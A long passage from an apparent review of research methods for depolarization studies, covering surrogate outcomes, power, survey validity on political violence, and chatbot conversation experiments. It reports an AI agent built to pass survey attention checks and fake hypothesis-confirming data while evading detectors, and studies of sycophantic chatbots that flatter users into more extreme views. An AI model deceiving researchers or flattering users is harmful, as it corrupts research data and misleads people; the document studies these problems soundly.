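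The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026), a study of proxy measures at the online retailer Zalando, mentions clickbait as an example. People who click more also tend to buy more, yet a clickbait headline can raise clicks and lower purchases. The surveys that link hostility towards the other party with weaker support for democratic norms also report correlations across people.

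Effect-size correlations are better evidence because they compare the effects of treatments. But as Bibaut and colleagues explain, they reveal the surrogate's causal effect on the outcome only if the treatments' effects on the outcome by other routes are unrelated to their effects on the surrogate. That assumption looks doubtful for the megastudy, since two of the four treatments that reduced animosity most also contained messages about democracy.

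### What 25 treatments can show

The table gives approximate 95 per cent intervals for some of the megastudy's effect-size correlations. Each interval is based on 25 data points and uses Fisher's transformation, the standard method for correlations.

| Effects compared | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Animosity and support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 | −0.16 to 0.59 |
| Animosity and support for partisan violence | −0.02 | −0.41 to 0.38 |
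| Animosity and support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Animosity and social distrust | 0.73 | 0.47 to 0.87 |
| Undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates | 0.75 | 0.50 to 0.88 |

The academics forecast 0.46 for each of the first two rows. That value lies outside the interval for violence, which is evidence against the forecast, but well inside the interval for undemocratic practices. The megastudy's 25 treatments can't distinguish no relationship between animosity and support for undemocratic practices from the moderately strong one that the academics predicted. The two may well be separate, but the megastudy doesn't show this, though it is often read that way.

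With 100 treatments and the same correlation of 0.25, the interval would narrow to about 0.06 to 0.43, which would exclude the forecast. Recruiting more participants instead wouldn't narrow it much.

DeMets and colleagues discuss a medical example with almost the same correlation as the one for animosity and undemocratic candidates. In a review of 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, a type of cancer immunotherapy, the correlation between effects on tumour response and effects on survival was 0.57 (interval 0.23 to 0.89). The reviewers advised against using tumour response as the main outcome in such trials.

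These intervals are probably too narrow. They treat the 25 treatments as a random draw from all possible treatments, but a panel picked them. A few unusual treatments can also dominate a correlation. Two treatments in the megastudy reduced support for undemocratic practices by about 5 points or more, while the next largest reduction was 2.2. Those two had middling effects on animosity, so they pull the correlation towards zero. Other treatments with unusually large effects could have pulled it the other way.

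### Two ways that noise distorts the correlations

A treatment's estimated effect differs from its true effect partly by chance, depending on who landed in which group. With about a thousand people per treatment, this chance error in the megastudy was typically around 0.6 points either way. That hardly matters for animosity, where effects ranged from nothing to 10 points, but it matters a great deal for violence, where every effect was under 3 points in either direction.

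Random error of this kind weakens correlations because it adds variation to the estimates that has nothing to do with the treatments. If random error accounted for 40 per cent of the variation in the estimated effects on violence, which is a plausible guess, a true correlation of 0.46 would appear as about 0.36 (0.46 × √0.6), just inside the interval for violence. The interval is therefore still evidence against the experts' forecast, but weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates had no random error.

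The other distortion arises because the same people answer both questions. If one treatment group happens to contain slightly calmer people, it will score lower on animosity and on violence, and the treatment will seem to have reduced both. Provenzano cites guidance from Meta that this produces a correlation between the estimated effects even when every experiment gives both groups the same thing. If two answers correlate at 0.3 across people, the estimated effects of 25 treatments that do nothing will tend to correlate at about 0.3. Bibaut and colleagues prove that running more experiments of the same size doesn't remove this bias, and offer ways to estimate the shared error and correct for it.

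The shared error is probably a small problem in the megastudy. On the same rough assumptions, a correlation of 0.3 across people would add only about 0.04 to the correlation between effects on animosity and effects on violence, because the effects on animosity were much larger than the noise. Shared error would be a serious problem in a set of experiments with tiny effects, such as those testing most changes to social media feeds.

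Researchers can also avoid shared error by splitting the sample. Provenzano randomly divided the customers in each of 262 experiments into halves, then estimated the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the final outcome in the other. Because the two estimates come from different people, their errors are unrelated. Political scientists with the raw data from a megastudy could do the same, though halving the groups makes each estimate noisier.

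Provenzano found that removing the shared error can make rankings of possible proxies less accurate. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method put two candidates in the right order 82 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the most aggressive correction. Proxies that were closely related to the final outcome across customers also tended to track it across experiments, so the "error" contained useful information. Researchers might therefore leave it in when choosing the best of ten survey questions, but they have to account for it when estimating how strongly two effects are related. It is unknown whether Zalando's pattern holds for political attitudes.

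### How many people a study needs

If no surrogate is good enough, researchers have to measure the outcome they care about, with enough participants to detect a change in it. The usual target is 80 per cent power, an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the effect is real. With two equal groups and a 5 per cent significance threshold, each group needs about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect in standard deviations, so an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

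Researchers can recruit fewer participants by asking the same question before the treatment and adjusting for the answer, as Piccardi and colleagues (2024) did in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Someone who disliked Republicans last month will probably dislike them now, and the adjustment removes that predictable part of the variation. If the earlier and later answers correlate at r, researchers need 1 − r² times as many people, which is 36 per cent as many at a correlation of 0.8.

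| True effect (SD) | People per group, no earlier answer | People per group, earlier answer correlated at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (roughly the megastudy's average effect on animosity) | 250 | 90 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 565 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.027 | 21,500 | 7,750 |

The bottom row shows the effect of reranking people's feeds on Stray and colleagues' polarization index. They split 9,386 participants between a control group and five algorithms, and received 3,739 responses to the final survey. They reported the effect as significant at the 5 per cent level. If the true effect is exactly what they measured, and their p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, an identical study would find a significant effect only about 50 to 75 per cent of the time. Studies with low power also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only estimates inflated by chance reach significance.

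Power matters just as much when a study finds no effect. Kim and colleagues estimated that talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with the participant changed support for partisan violence by −0.07 points, compared with an agreeable chatbot from the participant's own party. The interval ran from about −2.5 to 2.4, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the 2.0-point reduction from the megastudy's second-best treatment for violence. Saying that such a study found no effect on violence is fair only if the interval is reported too.

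### One main outcome, an index or a corrected family

There are three common ways to deal with the 40 per cent risk of a fluke that comes with testing ten unrelated outcomes.

The simplest approach is to name one primary outcome in advance and treat the others as exploratory. This keeps the full power of the 5 per cent test, but the team has to choose the right outcome. A team that chose animosity in the megastudy would have judged the exhausted-majority text a clear success.

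An index combines several questions into one score, so the team runs a single test. This works well when the treatment shifts all the questions by similar amounts. Suppose a treatment shifts two questions by 0.1 SD each, and the answers correlate at 0.5. The effect on their average is about 0.115 SD, and the study needs a quarter fewer people than it would to test either question alone. But if the treatment shifts only one of them, the effect on the average drops to 0.058 SD, and the study needs three times as many people as it would to test that question alone. An index is therefore a poor choice for outcomes that treatments tend to affect differently.

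The third option is to test every outcome and require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests, so with ten outcomes each needs a p-value below 0.005. Keeping 80 per cent power at that threshold takes about 70 per cent more people. The correction is also too strict when the outcomes are strongly correlated, because ten versions of the same question don't give ten independent chances of a false positive. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

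Stray and colleagues named ten primary outcomes and pooled their five algorithms, which avoided fifty separate tests. Three outcomes were significant at the 5 per cent level. If the algorithms did nothing and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of three or more significant results, so it's unlikely that all three are flukes. But the polarization result would fail a Bonferroni correction if its p-value was above 0.01. Piccardi and colleagues did preregister a correction for the seven other political attitudes they measured, including support for undemocratic practices, and none of those effects was significant after it.

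The megastudy's correlations are some help in deciding which outcomes to combine. Effects on the thermometer and the money game, the two parts of Voelkel and colleagues' animosity score, correlated at 0.83, a good reason to treat them as one outcome. Effects on support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates correlated at 0.75, so combining those is reasonable too. Support for violence needs a separate test because its highest correlation with any of the other seven outcomes was 0.27.

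## How far survey answers about politics can be trusted

Most of the effects described so far are changes in people's answers to survey questions. People who aren't paying attention, or who want to show support for their party, can give answers that don't reflect any real attitude. Researchers have therefore tested the questions, and the standard ones about political violence have performed poorly.

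### Careless answers that look like support for violence

By the early 2020s, survey estimates of American support for political violence ranged from 8 to 40 per cent. Many of the surveys used a question by the political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, which asks how justified it is for the respondent's own party "to use violence in advancing their political goals these days". Respondents choose one of five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted every answer except "not at all" as support.

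Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, point out that when four of a question's five answers count as support for violence, someone who answers at random has a four in five chance of being counted as a supporter. If 31 per cent of a sample answered at random and nobody supported violence, the survey would still show 24.8 per cent support (0.31 × 0.8). The word "violence" is also vague, so one person may picture a shove at a protest and another an assassination.

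Researchers ran four experiments on 4,904 Democrats and Republicans, starting two days after the attack on the US Capitol. In three of them, participants read a news story about a specific attack and said whether the attacker was justified. To find out who had read the story carefully, the researchers also asked which state the attack happened in, which the story mentioned more than once. The table shows the share who called a politically motivated attack justified.

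| Story | Everyone | Failed the reading check | Passed the reading check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver attacks political opponents (real events) | 21% | 38% | 12% |
| Partisan murder (invented) | 10% | 34% | 4% |
| Partisan murder, different survey panel | 10% | 28% | 6% |

In the first experiment, 20.6 per cent also said the driver was justified when the story left out the political motive, so the answers had little to do with politics. Nearly everyone who passed the check wanted the attacker charged, including 99 per cent of those who read the first murder story. In the fourth experiment, participants chose a sentence for a man convicted of a political crime, and fewer than 5 per cent of careful readers thought community service was enough for arson, assault with a deadly weapon or murder.

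Westwood and colleagues' median estimate of support for political violence was 2.9 per cent, compared with 18.5 per cent in earlier surveys. Careless respondents might really support violence more than careful ones do, but even under generous assumptions about them, overall support was at most 6.86 per cent.

Careless answers can also make unrelated attitudes seem connected, because people who answer one question carelessly tend to answer the next one the same way. When researchers used the older question and counted all respondents, people with the most aggressive personalities were 82 percentage points more likely to support violence than those with the least aggressive. The gap was 20 points when they used the specific questions and counted only careful readers. Kalmoe and Mason counter in a published reply that violent views are still linked to partisan context in both teams' data.

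Newer estimates based on questions about specific acts are also low. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 64,000 people over about a year and dropped almost 30 per cent for failing a simple attention check. Of the remaining 45,095, 3 per cent supported assault for political reasons and 1.7 per cent supported murder. According to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation* (2025), support for partisan murder was about 3 per cent in the weeks before the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, and 1 per cent in the weeks after.

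Westwood helped produce all of these low figures, so they aren't independent of each other. In *Support for Violence in the U.S.*, Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Kennedy asked 520 people whether "use of force" was justified to remove President Trump from office, then had an AI interviewer ask what they meant. About 33 per cent of Democrats agreed, but 57 per cent of those who did were thinking of legal means such as impeachment. Only about 8 per cent of Democrats seemed to endorse illegal violence in response to what Trump had done so far. With about 200 Democrats in the sample, the margin of error on that figure is roughly 4 points either way.

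Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) report the main contrary result in *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*. In their survey of 8,248 people, 35.6 per cent considered violence usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims. They avoided vagueness by defining violence as physical force that could cause pain or injury. They also did not count the answer "sometimes justified", to limit the influence of careless respondents.

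Counting people as supporters of violence if they endorse it on at least one of 20 items can inflate the total. If people who reject all violence ticked the wrong box on 1 per cent of items, 18 per cent of them would still count as supporters (1 − 0.99²⁰). Agreement with single statements in the same survey was much lower. For instance, 5.9 per cent agreed strongly or very strongly that patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country.

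Support for political violence also depends on the aim named in the question. Jacobson (2026) collected recent polls in *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?* In one, 7 per cent of Democrats accepted violence by someone in their party for a political goal. In another, more than 27 per cent considered violence justified to remove Trump. If the wording changes between the first and last survey of an experiment, researchers could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the treatment.

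### Little room to fall

A floor effect occurs when most people already score so low on an outcome that a treatment can't lower it much. In the megastudy, the control group averaged 10.8 out of 100 on support for partisan violence, so no treatment could have lowered the average by more than 10.8 points.

The average also doesn't show how few people a treatment could affect. The SD was 20.3, almost twice the average, which suggests that most people answered close to 0 and a minority answered much higher. If 70 per cent answered 0, the other 30 per cent would have to average 36. The best treatment lowered the overall average by 2.8 points, which would be a drop of about 9 points within that minority.

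Careless answers leave even less room for measured support to fall. Voelkel and colleagues asked a question much like Kalmoe and Mason's, without defining "violence". If 10 per cent of the control group had picked points on the scale at random, they would have averaged 50 and contributed 5 points to the group's average of 10.8. A video wouldn't change the answers of people who weren't paying attention, so only the remaining 5.8 points could fall, and a 2.8-point reduction would remove nearly half of the real support. The 10 per cent is a guess, but the calculation shows why a small effect on this question is hard to interpret.

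When scores for support for violence start near 0, they can still rise but have little room to fall, which is called a floor effect. Finding no reduction is therefore weak evidence that the treatment could not help, but an increase deserves attention.

Researchers who want a measure with more room for answers to vary can ask about support for intimidation or for restricting opponents' freedoms. Good Authority describes a study in which respondents named the politician they thought was doing the most harm, and nearly 20 per cent supported sharing that person's location online. Polarization Research Lab's *Americans reject political violence, but see it as an imminent threat* (2025) reports that, after Charlie Kirk's death, 35 per cent of respondents supported shutting down media companies that promote hostility.

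### Guesses about the other side

Many depolarization treatments correct people's beliefs about the other party. Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, doubt that people hold these beliefs firmly enough for a correction to matter. They surveyed 9,810 partisans repeatedly between autumn 2022 and autumn 2023. The same person's estimate of how much the other side supported violence or undemocratic practices often shifted by 16 to 23 percentage points from one survey to the next, according to the journal's summary, *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024). Hostile attitudes stayed fairly stable.

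If these beliefs caused hostility, hostility should have risen and fallen with them. An ordinary drift of 20 points, which happens every few weeks without any treatment, should affect someone's attitudes about half as much as a correction that lowers their estimate by 40 points. Dias and colleagues conclude that natural variation would probably overwhelm the effect of a correction within a month.

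The swings could also mean that people have a steady impression that the other side is dangerous but don't know how to express it as a percentage. The number would then be noisy, but the impression could still matter. The experiments by Dias and colleagues are better evidence against that reading. Participants who saw accurate figures changed their estimates of the other party but not their own support for undemocratic practices. Others saw false statistics that made the other party look worse than they had thought, and they also updated their estimates but did not become more hostile or more supportive of violence.

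Those three experiments had 2,846 participants in total. If each had two groups of about 475, it could reliably detect effects of about 4 points on the megastudy's scale for undemocratic practices. It could therefore reliably detect the effect of the megastudy's best correction (5.8 points) but not that of its second-best (2.2 points).

Other results on corrections are mixed. Mernyk, Pink and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence*, found that correcting people's beliefs about the other party reduced their support for violence. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found no robust effect on support for violence or undemocratic practices. Dias and colleagues pooled 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and judged the evidence for corrections weak. Some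 corrections seem to work when effects are measured the same day, as the megastudy's did, but not reliably.

Part of the misperception may also come from how researchers measure it. Lelkes reports in *American partisans misperceive the diversity, not the extremity, of other partisans' attitudes* that a popular question format and inattentive participants inflate estimates of how extreme people think the other side is. When the true figure is 3 per cent, anyone who answers at random will usually overestimate it greatly. If a study recruits people whose answers are the most exaggerated, those who answered at random will often be closer to the truth the next time they are asked, so the study needs a control group to show that its correction had any effect.

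### Cheering for the party

Factual questions have a similar problem. When asked whether the economy grew under a president they dislike, some people give the answer that favours their side, whatever they know. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's 2009 and Donald Trump's 2017 inaugurations and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15 per cent of Trump voters picked the other photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

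Researchers can measure this cheering by paying for correct answers. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found that small payments shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by 55 per cent in one experiment and 60 per cent in another. When they also paid people for admitting they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80 per cent. That suggests much of the gap consists of cheering and guesswork.

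Paying respondents for correct answers doesn't necessarily reveal their sincere beliefs, because someone who distrusts official unemployment figures may still give them to collect the money. Cheering also varies by question. Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, found little sign of it in people's stated belief in political rumours. In one of Westwood and colleagues' experiments on violence, only 3.6 per cent of participants were partisan cheerleaders and 2.7 per cent were trolls, and removing both groups barely changed average support for violence.

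An experimental treatment might make people's answers more accurate only by making them less keen to cheer for their party, without changing their beliefs. Researchers can check for this by paying a random half of each group, treatment and control, for correct answers. If the treatment still improves accuracy among the people who are paid, it has probably changed more than cheering.

### Telling researchers what they want to hear

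Direct tests of demand effects are fairly reassuring. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five experimental designs with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. Knowing the expectation didn't change the treatment effects. Even paying participants to answer as the researchers expected didn't consistently produce the expected answers.

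De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, hinted to some people that the researchers expected high answers on 11 standard tasks, and to others that they expected low ones. The hints changed answers by about 0.13 SD on average, which is modest but close to the megastudy's largest reduction in support for violence, 0.14 SD.

Chatbot studies could be more distorted by participants' wish to please the researchers than the ordinary survey experiments Mummolo and Peterson tested, in which the treatment is usually a short text. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a friendly chatbot speaking for the other party can easily guess why the next question is about that party. If the control group goes straight to the questions, it has no such clue. Any wish to please then affects only the treated group, and the researchers will count it as part of the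 chatbot's effect.

Asking the same question before and after the conversation could make the study's purpose even more obvious. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs across six studies and found that repeating the question mostly gave the same results as asking it once. This is a good reason to keep the earlier question, since it allows a study to use many fewer participants, though the six studies didn't test chatbots.

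A control group that also talks to a chatbot is the better protection against participants giving answers they think the researchers want. Kim and colleagues compared political conversations with each other, so participants in every group could guess that the study was about AI and politics. They also presented their follow-up survey, at least four weeks later, as an unrelated study, which gave participants less reason to repeat such answers. But if an effect has disappeared by then, the design can't show whether participants were only being polite at first or their attitudes really changed temporarily.

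A neutral conversation won't remove every difference between the groups, because defending an opinion can change it. According to *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, a report from IDEA, a democracy institute at Ohio State, people who explained their views to an AI interviewer became slightly more polarized on immigration and tariffs. The interview in Kennedy's study may likewise have shaped some of the views it was meant to clarify.

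### Respondents who aren't people

Most of these experiments recruit from opt-in online panels, which pay volunteers to answer surveys. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered surveys as a made-up person. According to the abstract, the agent passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks. It could also infer a researcher's hypothesis and produce data that supported it, which amounts to an automated demand effect.

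Westwood's paper showed that AI can fake survey answers, but it did not show that this is common. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey from a link is much easier than staying undetected in a panel that tracks accounts over time. They also complain that nobody can check the central result because Westwood withheld the code. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

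Prolific also funded the best available count of survey responses that probably didn't come from humans. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes the study, which flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor and inconsistent, more like those of old scripted bots than those of modern chatbots, which outperformed humans on nearly all the quality measures.

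Prolific's detector had caught all 125 test surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Because the test was small, the detector could still miss about 2 per cent of similar AI responses, and perhaps far more from an agent designed to avoid detection. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the detector. The study probably shows that ordinary chatbots weren't answering in large numbers on the main panels at the time, but better disguised ones could have gone unnoticed.

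People also cheat on surveys. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes researcher Leib Litman's finding of a global trade in survey fraud, in which people buy and sell worker accounts. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* explains why its panel is a poor target for fraud. Pew selects home addresses at random and invites people by post, so nobody can volunteer to join, and an average member who used AI for every survey would earn about $22 a month. A fraudster with several opt-in accounts could in theory make $30,000. Pew also says that opt-in polls often give similar results to its own on common opinions but are unreliable on rare ones, including support for political violence.

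The harm fake respondents do to an experiment depends on how they answer. Those that ignore the treatment dilute its effect, so if they made up 16 per cent of a sample, a true 5-point effect would look like 4.2 points. Those that guess the hypothesis are worse, because they can create a false effect. If 1 per cent of a sample were agents that answered 20 points lower when assigned to the treatment group, the false effect would be 0.2 points. At 16 per cent, it would be 3.2 points, larger than any reduction in support for violence in the megastudy.

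## Chatbot conversations and feelings towards the other party

Getting Democrats and Republicans to talk to each other is an old idea for reducing dislike between them, but researchers find it hard to learn from real conversations why feelings change. A Democrat who talks to a Republican is usually also talking to someone who disagrees with her. If her feelings change, researchers can't tell whether his party or his opinions changed them. A chatbot can play a Republican who agrees with her as easily as one who doesn't, so researchers can vary party and opinions separately.

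### Varying party and opinion separately

Kim and colleagues ran this experiment in September 2025 with 1,983 Democrats and Republicans. Participants chose the political issue that mattered most to them, wrote a few sentences about it, and then had a short conversation with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers told participants which party the chatbot represented and prompted the chatbot to agree or disagree with what the participants had written. The chatbot could be an ally from the participant's own party or an opponent from the other.

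Kim and colleagues expected feelings to change most when party and opinion didn't match, because people learn little from an encounter that goes as they expected. The table shows results straight after the conversation, compared with people who talked to an ally who agreed with them. All scales run from 0 to 100, and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Outcome | Ally who disagrees | Opponent who agrees | Opponent who disagrees |
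|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −3.12 | −5.29 | −3.02 |
| Warmth towards own party | −2.28 | −1.03 | about −0.7 |
| Warmth towards the other party | about +0.9 | +4.27 | +2.28 |
| Perceived distance between the parties on the issue | −4.62 | −9.64 | about −0.9 |

The disagreeing ally had a smaller effect than the agreeing opponent in the first row, but the two also changed different feelings. People who talked to an agreeing opponent mostly warmed to the other party, while people who talked to a disagreeing ally mostly cooled on their own. Partisan animosity hardly changed among those who talked to the disagreeing ally. The disagreeing ally had a significant effect only among Democrats, while the agreeing opponent affected members of both parties.

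Some of the 5.29 points could come from people growing more partisan after an ally agreed with them. The comparison can't separate this effect from people softening after meeting an agreeable opponent.

Many participants also misread their chatbot's position. Only 54 per cent of those who talked to a disagreeing ally said afterwards that it mostly disagreed with them, perhaps because the researchers had instructed all the chatbots to stay civil. Among people who read the chatbot's position correctly, the effect of an agreeing opponent grew to 6.1 points, while the effect of a disagreeing opponent shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that their main estimates are conservative. They may be right, but people who notice a polite disagreement probably differ from people who miss it, so this subgroup comparison loses some of the protection of random assignment.

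Participants' positions on their chosen issue didn't change. Neither did their support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices, though this may be a floor effect, since most answers were already below 20 out of 100.

At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a second survey. The effect of talking to an agreeing opponent on affective polarization had shrunk to −1.2 points (interval about −3.4 to 1.0), so most of it had probably gone. The only effect that clearly lasted was on a belief. People who had talked to a disagreeing ally still placed their own party about 4 points further from themselves on the issue.

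### A stand-in for the typical opponent

Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, prompted a chatbot to answer as a typical supporter of the other party and asked participants to find out what that party thinks. If people's stereotypes are exaggerated, even an ordinary portrayal should correct them. The researchers ran five preregistered studies with 3,960 people in total.

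| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 608, both parties | Talking to an AI opponent or a human one | To avoid a three-minute talk, people would spend 5.1 minutes (AI) or 9.7 minutes (human) contemplating their own death |
| 500, both parties | Before and after a ten-minute chat, no control group | Warmth towards the other party rose 4.3 points; beliefs about its views became more accurate |
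| 679 Democrats | Ten-minute chat, a chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, against 17.0 and 17.1 |
| 1,069, both parties | Five-minute chat or cats and dogs | 67% chose a real conversation with an opponent, against 61% |
| 924 of 1,104 Democrats returned after a week | Five-minute chat or cats and dogs | Warmth 9.75 points higher at once, 1.0 point higher after a week |

Most of the gap in the first result came from a minority of participants who badly wanted to avoid a human opponent. The typical participant barely distinguished between the two opponents, with a median of 3.0 minutes for the AI and 3.4 for the human.

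Participants may have become more accurate because they learned from a chatbot that exaggerated the other party's views less than they did. Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.2 on a five-point scale of how much they care about buying green products. Republicans' own answers averaged 3.7, and the Republican chatbot's averaged 3.1. Without a control group, though, this study can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice.

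The studies with a control chatbot are stronger evidence about warmth, since both chat groups spent the same time talking to an AI. But they are more prone to demand effects than Kim and colleagues' design, because only one group talked about politics. They also recruited only Democrats, who warmed more than Republicans in the before-and-after study, so the 10- to 12-point gains probably overstate what the chatbot would do for partisans in general.

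Kim and colleagues' disagreeing opponent, the nearest equivalent in their experiment, raised warmth by only 2.3 points. The task may be one reason for the smaller effect, since their participants wrote down their own view and then heard a reply to it, while Lira Luttges and colleagues asked people to learn about the other side. The topic may also matter, because Democrats were so wrong about Republicans' views on the environment that almost any correction made Republicans look better.

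The choice of a real conversation is the most interesting outcome, because participants had to do whichever task they picked. The effect was a modest six percentage points, and the interval only narrowly excluded zero. The alternative was three minutes of thinking about death, whereas in ordinary life people who don't want to talk to an opponent can do something else.

After a week, the preregistered analysis found no significant effect on warmth, with an interval from −0.4 to 2.5 points. Because many ratings were near zero, the researchers also used a different method, which suggested that about a fifth of the effect remained. Pooling these data with a follow-up of the earlier study of Democrats gave a small but significant effect of 0.12 SD, though the researchers describe the pooling as exploratory.

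Lira Luttges and colleagues didn't test social distance or support for antidemocratic action, so their results can't show whether attitudes to democracy changed along with the warmth. The 2024 megastudy gives little reason to assume that they did.

### Arguments move opinions, tone moves feelings

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found roughly the reverse of Kim and colleagues' result. In December 2024, 811 Americans who favored or opposed more support for Ukraine spent about six minutes with a chatbot. One version argued for the middle option, keeping support at its current level. The other tried to make people feel validated in their existing opinion.

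People who talked to the persuasive chatbot moved about 0.4 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the validated group, and a difference remained a month later. They also reported a better understanding of people with a very different opinion, but they rated those people no more warmly and were no more likely to think that they shared their moral values. In a second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared the chatbot with human persuaders and a written text. None of the three had a significant effect on how much of a dollar participants gave to someone on the other side.

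*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) helps to explain why opinions and feelings don't always change together. Across two experiments with 1,035 Americans, chatbots argued against each participant's most extreme position. Some argued bluntly, while others acknowledged the participant's view and asked questions. A control group chatted about firefighters.

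Both styles made positions less extreme by almost the same amount (0.28 SD for the blunt chatbot and 0.27 SD for the listening one). Only the listening chatbot made people warmer towards those who disagreed with them, by 0.23 SD compared with the control group and 0.55 SD compared with the blunt chatbot. These results suggest that people's positions shifted because of the arguments, while their feelings towards opponents depended on the chatbot's manner. Hruschka and Appel measured everything straight after the conversation, so they can't say how long either change lasts.

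The thermometers in both papers measured feelings towards people who hold a different opinion on one issue, not towards supporters of the other party. Those groups overlap, but these results and those of Kim and colleagues reflect slightly different feelings.

In one experiment, feelings towards the other party improved while attitudes to democracy got worse. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 527 Democrats and Republicans either argued with a chatbot or wrote an essay, and had to either defend their own view or argue against it. Among those who defended their own view, people who argued with the chatbot narrowed the gap between their ratings of the two sides by 0.33 SD more than essay writers did, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.058). Their support for democratic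 norms fell by 0.35 SD relative to the essay writers (p = 0.024).

Only 58 people wrote essays, split between the two versions, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests. Before the task, 44 per cent of answers on democratic norms were already at the top of the scale, so support could fall more easily than rise. This is weak evidence that arguing with chatbots reduces support for democracy, but it is a good reason to check for this effect in other chatbot experiments.

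### Why user ratings mislead

Companies that run chatbots can collect user ratings cheaply, so a developer of a depolarizing chatbot might be tempted to use them to measure success. Kim and colleagues' results show what would happen if they did. The first two columns are in points on five-point scales, and the third is their index of discussion quality in summed SD units. Each row is again a comparison with an agreeing ally.

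| Chatbot | Satisfaction | Willingness to talk again | Discussion quality | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opponent who agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 | about +0.3 | −5.29 |
| Ally who disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 | +0.06 | −3.12 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 | about +0.5 | −3.02 |

A developer who relied on either user rating would choose the agreeing ally, which did worst on polarization and no better than any other chatbot on discussion quality. Discussion quality was highest with a disagreeing opponent, because people wrote longer replies that engaged more closely with what the chatbot had written. People also trusted AI more after talking to an agreeing ally than after any of the other three conversations.

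The willingness column shows how willing participants were to talk to the group their chatbot represented. Participants whose chatbot represented the other party were therefore answering about that party, and some of their reluctance probably existed before the experiment.

Walter found the same conflict. People enjoyed the persuasive chatbot less than the validating one, trusted it less and felt that it addressed their concerns less well, yet it was the one that moderated their views. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, ratings matched the outcomes better. People were far more willing to talk again to the listening chatbot, which was the one that increased warmth, than to the blunt one. But a developer who relied on that rating would not have learned that the two chatbots changed opinions equally.

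Across the three experiments in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, which had 3,285 participants, people consistently preferred chatbots that validated their political views. Short conversations with those chatbots made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so users' preferences and bias ratings wouldn't reveal the increase in extremity and certainty.

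People may know why they like flattering chatbots. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 55 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* describes a similar problem outside politics, in experiments with 2,405 people. Flattering chatbots made participants less willing to repair a personal conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet they still trusted and preferred these chatbots.

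Satisfaction is still worth measuring because it is a reasonable guide to whether people will keep using a chatbot. A chatbot that reduces animosity won't do much good if people close it after two messages. An unpleasant conversation isn't necessarily useful, either. People were least satisfied with Kim and colleagues' disagreeing ally, and it barely changed their feelings about the other party.

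### One paid conversation with an invented partisan

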